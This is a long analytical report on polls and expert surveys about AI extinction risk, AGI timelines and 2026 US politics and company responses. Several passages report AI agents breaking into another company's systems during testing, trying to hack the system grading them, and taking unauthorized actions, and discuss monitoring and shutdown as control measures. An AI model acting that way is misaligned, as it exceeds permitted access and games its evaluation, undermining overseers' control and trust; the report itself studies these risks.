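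That leaves about 2% of voters who both expect extinction and make AI a priority. Roughly one in thirteen voters who expect extinction makes AI a priority, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest, and rounding could account for much of that difference. Voters who think AI will probably kill everyone seem barely more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

Salience also depends on the question asked, as the figures below show. They come from Jain, Gallup, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

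| What pollsters asked | Subject | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, with no list | Advancement of computers or technology | 1% or less in each of seven monthly polls (Gallup) |
| Choose the most important issue | AI data centres | 3% (NBC News poll, in Reason) |
| Choose two top issues | AI | 6% (Jain) |
| Is this very important to your vote? | AI | 44% (Pew Research Center) |
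| Was this a major factor in your vote? | AI data centres | Over half (CBS News) |

The rows cover slightly different subjects, but in general about half of people include AI when they can call any number of issues important, and few choose it when they must choose between issues. Pew's 44% means little by itself, because AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, just below gun policy and just above the size of the federal government. The economy came first at 84%. Democratic voters (54%) were more likely than Republican ones (34%) to call AI very important.

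Most of the concern the public expresses is about the economy. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults taken around the start of October, found that half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 48% for people being unable to find jobs and 73% for the price of food and consumer goods.

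Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, held these views together. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe people out, and said there was nothing he could do to control how AI evolves. People who feel helpless about a danger have little reason to base their vote on it. They also had little basis for choosing a party on the issue, since few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either one was better at handling AI.

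### Whether AI moved votes in November 2026

The strongest evidence that it did comes from local ballot measures on data centres. Reason counted 41, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and found that the side opposed to data centres won all but two. Landes counted fewer restrictions passed, but also found that voters mostly sided against the industry. Communities that put such a measure on the ballot had usually argued over data centres already, so these results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

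The effect on contests between candidates is much less certain. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all ran on platforms that took a hard line on data centres. In CBS exit polls, most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats.

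But the exit polls also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates anyway. Opponents of data centres were more likely to vote Democratic partly because Democrats are more opposed to begin with. Reason accepts that data centres mattered, but concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set anyone apart. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the theme more in places they were already likely to lose.

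Trump's unpopularity also makes it harder to isolate an effect. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump. *Reason* argues that anger about data centres adds to anger about prices, because voters mainly fear higher electricity bills. That is plausible, and it would mean that data centres lost Republicans some votes, but not that fear of superintelligence did.

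### Using AI while opposing data centres

Many Americans who are uneasy about AI still use it. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 40% used AI regularly, including half of college graduates, and 73% were worried about its increased use. Even if the other 27% all used AI regularly, at least 13% of Americans would be both worried and regular users, which is about a third of all regular users.

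People can worry about AGI and use chatbots every day without being hypocritical. A worker who gives up a chatbot loses its help and does almost nothing to reduce the danger, just as one driver who gives up a car does almost nothing to slow climate change. So daily use is poor evidence that people don't mean what they tell pollsters.

A few hundred determined residents can sometimes stop a new data centre, because it often needs local approval. Opposition is broad. In March, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data centre in their community. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) lists their main reasons as electricity costs, water use and noise. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that seven in ten were opposed, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. ABC's figure in October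 was 72%, with opposition from 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans.

Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked such leaders. Even among Republican voters, those who disliked these leaders outnumbered those who liked them by about three to one.

Opposition to data centres may not be a reaction to AGI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described the fear of extinction and dislike of data centres in the Politico results as "two distinct channels of opposition". The reasons people gave Quinnipiac for opposing data centres, such as water use and noise, support that reading, since they could also apply to a building full of ordinary web servers.

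Two other findings suggest that people object to more than noise and bills in their own neighbourhood. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new data centres anywhere in the United States, only six points fewer than the share who opposed one nearby. City residents, who are much less likely to live near the construction, were nearly as opposed to a local data centre (69%) as suburban residents (72%).

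The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether they would prefer a local ban on data centres or allowing them. When the alternative to a ban was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with protections for workers. Those rules would not reduce electricity bills or noise, so some of the opposition must be to AI itself, unless people simply welcomed any compromise. The rules combined job protections with safeguards against extreme risks, so the result can't show which of the two reduced support for the ban.

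Concern about AI's environmental impact is also growing. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports an AP-NORC poll in which 53% of adults were highly concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier. About six in ten supported limits on the number of new data centres.

Demonstrations by groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI, like petitions, show how strongly some people feel, but they can't show how common that view is because participants are self-selected. Local ballots are a better measure of public action because they also count residents who disagree.

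### Beyond the United States

All these polls sampled Americans, and people elsewhere may see AI quite differently. For a study of national priorities that was not about AI, Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

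Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world’s concerns, report finds* (2026) reports that in the median country, 23% named the economy as a concern and 10% named work. American voters' low priority for AI is therefore probably not unique to the United States. The results don't measure how dangerous people in those countries think AI is, since Jain's voters could expect extinction and still put other issues first.

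The United States was one of only nine countries where politics was the most common answer. Taiwan was the only one where a significantly higher share of people named politics than in the United States, and Axios pointed to China's growing political pressure on the island. If that pressure explains the Taiwanese answers, people can put a threat to their whole society first once they live with it every day.

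## Disagreement inside the technical community

Even the people who research and build AI disagree about how dangerous it is. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, considers it effectively zero. Journalists tend to hide this range when they report what "AI researchers" think. Depending on the survey they pick, they report that researchers either take the risk of extinction seriously or hardly think about it.

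### What researchers say worries them most

The reassuring headlines come from the survey that O'Donovan and colleagues ran at University College London (UCL) between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had doctorates, and 81% were men. The sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. Only 23% worked in industry or government, so employees of the few companies that train the largest models can have been at most a small part of the sample.

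As a group they were positive about AI. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. But two thirds held the creators of AI systems responsible for what those systems do, and a majority said the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

The survey's best-known question asked people for their one greatest worry and drew 3,718 written answers. The team sorted these by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%. Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, just behind inequality and the difficulty of seeing inside AI models.

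A ranking like this depends on how finely the researchers divide the answers. Four other categories are close to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they come to at most 12%, which would put them above malicious use. But worries about how people use AI are also split into several categories, and the UCL team found at least one of them in nearly a quarter of answers. Worries about use still lead by about two to one, a much smaller margin than the 3% figure for existential risk suggests. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story".

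### Believing that AGI is inevitable

The UCL team also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Across the whole sample, four in ten opposed that goal and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025).

Existential risk or alignment was also the main worry for more of the believers (5%) than non-believers (1%), while hype was the main worry for 10% of non-believers and 2% of believers.

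The same belief goes with both wanting speed and fearing catastrophe, partly because the people who want speed and the people who fear catastrophe may be different. Only one believer in twenty named existential risk, so nearly all the believers who wanted speed could have been thinking of something else. Someone who expects machines to match human intellect also has more to hope for, and more to fear, than someone who expects a better search engine.

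The belief that AGI is inevitable is also by itself a reason to build it quickly, because delay looks pointless if the technology will arrive anyway. De Garis gave his Cosmists much the same argument. A researcher could accept it and still worry a great deal about AGI.

The cause could also run the other way, since enthusiasts may find it easier to believe that the technology they like will succeed. The team did not define AGI or give a date, so a researcher who thinks that anything physically possible will be built within a few centuries could agree that AGI is inevitable without expecting to live to see it.

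### Why two large surveys produced opposite headlines

The alarming headlines come from an October 2023 AI Impacts survey that asked researchers for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the plainest version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

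An open-ended survey question that asks for one worry records only each person's top concern. If a hundred researchers all ranked extinction second, each behind a different everyday harm, none would name it and the survey would show 0%, even though extinction would be their most widely shared worry.

Researchers who ask for a probability raise the subject themselves and collect a number from everyone, including people who had never considered it. In the AI Impacts survey, only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. That is close to the share of UCL respondents who wrote about some form of losing control, so the two samples may not differ much.

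Experts give a third kind of answer when asked about severe harm. Misinformation is a common worry, but few of them expect it to be the worst harm from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a late-2025 Delphi study, in which 272 international experts answered the same questions over several rounds. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports the probabilities they gave for mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030. AI acquiring dangerous capabilities ranked first at 21.5%, compared with 12.8% for false information.

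Karanam's subtitle, that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about existential risk, is therefore too strong. It is also an overstatement to say that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction, because the AI Impacts question also included futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

### The argument over method

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey asked the wrong thing. They say it treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the variety and uncertainty that are normal in science and leaves no room for someone who would describe the danger differently. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

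Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had replied to an earlier UCL report in October 2025. She accepts that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts. But governments bet on the future whenever they decide to speed up or restrain a technology, and AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Rough numbers can also refute the once common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

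Grace also defended the survey against the suspicion that it had steered respondents towards concern about extinction. Half of them rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. She criticised the UCL survey for excluding a fifth of its completed questionnaires and for reporting no attempt to measure who had declined to answer.

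Grace has the stronger argument about steering. The criticism that the survey hides variety is also weak, because AI Impacts published the spread of answers. The UCL question arguably hides more variety, since it records only one worry per person.

The survey figures are less reliable than either side's headlines suggest. The median probability of extinction was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general and 10% when it asked about humans failing to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Grace also cites a 2023 study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples such as the odds of death by lightning. She doubts that this explains her result, because a person who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That is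 a good reply about the median, but the effect of question format is still far larger than the disagreements these surveys are meant to measure.

### Doubts about scaling, and what happened next

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. According to The Decoder, 67% were academics and 53% were in North America. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the survey's findings that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

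Company leaders were making very different predictions at the time. Barfield, who covered the survey for the news agency AFP, quoted Amodei's view that AGI could come as early as 2026 and reported that many researchers saw such talk as marketing.

These surveys are out of date because the systems their respondents had in mind are obsolete. Researchers' forecasts were already getting earlier before then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. It also reports a 2025 survey in which one quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. OpenAI announced an AI proof of one of these problems in September 2026.

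Progress on software has been similar. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete by the hours a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions a panel made in April and May 2026, when the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours.

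None of this proves that the 76% were wrong about scaling, since companies have changed their methods as well as their budgets. Researchers remain split. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, though almost half of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports, apparently from the same survey, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. These figures are rough, because the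 survey had only 103 respondents and there is little information on how Cybernews found them.

### Safety leaders and a mixed panel

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on catastrophic risks, answered questions about AGI. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. AGI here meant AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

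The Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so not all of its "experts" belong to the technical community. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving is somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

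It is hard to say which definition is more demanding, since one requires robots and the other requires outperforming very good professionals at all desk work. But a gap of around twenty years is too large for wording alone to explain.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
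| Expert panel, May to June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which defines "rapid" progress as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The panellists disagree about risk partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two who agreed on how dangerous rapid progress would be could still give very different overall estimates. The panel answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

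Safety leaders gave the highest figure, as one would expect of people invited to a meeting about existential risk. The organisers warned that the sample leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved their time. More surprisingly, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. On average they wanted slightly less effort spent on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and much more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more effort on misaligned AI. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed more resources.

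### The case for AI as a normal technology

O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay is the most developed argument against planning for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic measures, and that its effects will take decades to unfold. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

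"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants the model to prescribe drugs must test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. The essay argues that adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm, which gives society time to notice problems in the most dangerous uses.

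Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of intelligence as a single scale on which AI will leave people far behind. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, which people have always used tools to increase. They argue that in some important tasks, such as forecasting political events, chance limits how well anyone can do. More intelligence would add little in these tasks, and trained people with ordinary AI tools might do nearly as well as a superintelligence.

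On this view, engineers can control AI even if it doesn't have the right goals. They can limit a system's permissions, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other hazardous machinery. The authors expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

Some researchers argue that nobody has the evidence to put a meaningful probability on catastrophe, though they do not rule it out. They therefore think governments should not base drastic policies on such estimates. They prefer resilience measures that help whichever view turns out to be right, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies not to fail.

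The UCL results only partly fit this view. Most respondents worried about what people do with AI, but about half also thought AGI was inevitable. A person can fear misuse because they expect AI to become extremely powerful.

The events of 2026 are a bigger problem for the argument. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against accidents inside the laboratory. The response, however, looked fairly normal, and was much like what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each team to meet set criteria before going back.

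The deeper disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. If it does, laboratories could produce several generations of models in the time an institution needs to adjust to one. Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adjust.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 several people at the leading companies said publicly that AI was now helping to build its successors and that nobody was ready. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, who had blamed campaigners' rhetoric for violence against AI companies and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic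 futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon but stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10%, and thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

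Others outside the companies agreed. Hinton told the BBC that an estimate of 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, whom Muehlhauser had once counted among the optimists, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

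A handful of statements can't show what most employees believe. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how high the stakes were, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, understanding the danger is not enough to make a company stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also quotes his claim that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That claim goes further than the one made by Hubinger, who gave a probability for the next ten years and spoke only for himself.

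### Slowing down without stopping

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he now believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

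He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had behaved like a fanatical collective when they attacked Hugging Face. They had even tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow.

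On 30 November Amodei went further. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

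OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to pass certain thresholds until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means a better model.

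Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wanted safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Unlike Amodei, they argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it became too much smarter than people (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). On this view, better alignment research would never be enough to justify unlimited progress. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

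Technical people outside the companies disagreed about what these promises were worth. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay, and that the company had already disclosed it in October in its filing to sell shares. The engineer accepted that some delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but noted that Anthropic had still released its new products. The blogger thezvi, by contrast, argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the danger is much greater than Amodei allows, and that even the best safety practice Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy is "woefully inadequate".

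Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The delay did not halt all progress, but even if it had, a company moving at that speed would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had at the old pace.

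## What political elites say and do about AGI

Amodei's plan for slowing AI needs a law to limit how fast AI can improve itself and, later, agreements with authoritarian states. Companies can provide neither, so the plan depends on whether people in government see the same danger. Many Americans who work on national security do, judging by a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published in September 2026. The US government's actions that year were less consistent, ranging from a sudden block on one company's models to a safety agreement without penalties.

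### Who answered the national security survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. IST offered each respondent $150. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Department of Defense and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, but only 17% had worked in or for Congress. The results are therefore better evidence about the executive branch than about legislators.

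The team warns that a sample recruited this way probably overrepresents people who already think AI is an important issue, and that it covers only Americans. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, which can favour options near the top. People who were interviewed may also have given more socially acceptable answers.

The Future of Life Institute both supported the project and was IST's partner in it. IST says that supporters do not determine its conclusions, but the campaign group was closely involved in the work. Its head of AI and national security spoke at the launch, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

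The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed days before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The same people might well give higher estimates of the danger today.

### What they expect from AGI

IST defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected them in 2032, a year earlier than safety leaders did when they answered a similar question in February. The median date for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said it would never happen.

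| Event | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| AGI-like systems emerge | 63% expected them by 2032, and 80% by 2035 |
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median probability 33%, with the middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% put the probability at 10% or more |
| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority put the probability below 1% |

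The estimates fall steeply as the outcome gets worse. They are consistent only if most respondents think people would usually survive a loss of control and recover from it. Some of the wide spread in answers probably comes from respondents reading the question about control differently. Someone who thinks of a single agent escaping from a test, as OpenAI's did, could reasonably answer 75%, while someone who thinks of humanity permanently losing control of its affairs could answer 15% and be just as worried.

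At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median respondent thought it twice as likely that people would stay in control.

Asked for the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. Most did not rank loss of control first. In a Quinnipiac poll of the public, more people were likewise worried about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

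### How the 61% is built

IST calculated that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they accept by comparing two answers from each respondent. The first was their estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. The second was the highest risk of catastrophe they thought worth running for the sake of American leadership in AI. Both answers were ranges, such as 1% to just under 5%.

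Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions, partly because 24% said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level of risk. The published percentages imply that 25 of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range, and 22 put it in a lower one. The 61% figure is the 25 and the 9 combined, as a share of the 56.

Adding the 9 is questionable because a person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and would accept 4% chooses the same range twice, although the risk is well below their limit. The share who clearly judged the risk too high is 45%, so IST is wrong to say in a heading that "most experts" place the risk above their own threshold.

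The other 55 people, who left one of the questions open, matter even more. The 34 respondents at or above their limit are 31% of the whole sample. The true figure would be 31% if all 55 would have judged the risk acceptable, and 80% if none would have. Nobody can tell which is closer, since people may refuse to name an acceptable level because they think any such risk is intolerable or because they think the exercise is meaningless.

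The result also reflects strict limits on acceptable risk as much as high estimates of the danger. About a third of respondents (35%) would accept only a risk below 1%, so an estimated 2% chance of catastrophe exceeds their limit. Another 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more.

These practitioners' answers to IST's policy questions didn't suggest that they wanted to stop AI. On the choice between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. But only 10% wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

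### Local officials before the current debate

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. Democratic support rose from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved to 16 points.

The officials also became much more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected a good effect and 55% a bad one. The obvious candidate for the cause is the arrival of a product that anyone could try, though the researchers can't rule out others.

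Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms from AI but disagreed more about what to do. Democrats supported nearly every remedy more strongly, including higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules and regulation to make AI systems safe and fair. So persuading more officials that AI is dangerous would not by itself get the parties to agree on a law.

Although these officials wanted government to regulate AI, only 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about it, and 52% felt inadequately informed.

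Both surveys took place before AI agents could do much on their own, and their questions were mostly about surveillance, jobs and misinformation. They show how much officials' views on AI can change in a year, but not what county commissioners think about AGI in 2026.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

Donald Trump returned to office promising to remove rules on AI and revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some of IST's respondents may have helped carry out that strategy while privately doubting it.

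In June the administration partly changed course. Trump had planned to sign a broad order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. He signed a narrower version on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Under that order, government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and use them to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

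Ten days later, the government acted as if it had licensing powers anyway. It used export controls against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

Two weeks later, before any ban, OpenAI gave in to pressure from the administration and confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

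Companies still had few rules to follow. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a government that says AI should not be regulated but intervenes company by company.

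Some people who want stronger rules defend the June order. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it creates what a compulsory system would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. That is right, since a later Congress could attach legal duties to the test. But while the test is classified and the framework secret, neither the public nor a company's rivals can know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it evenly.

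Both the order and the action against Anthropic were responses to hacking. They fit national security practitioners' top worry, misuse by adversaries, much better than the worry that people will lose control of AGI.

### The White House accord

Trump's statements changed quickly in the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Within three weeks he had signed a safety agreement with AI companies and announced a task force. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

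Trump and six executives signed the agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

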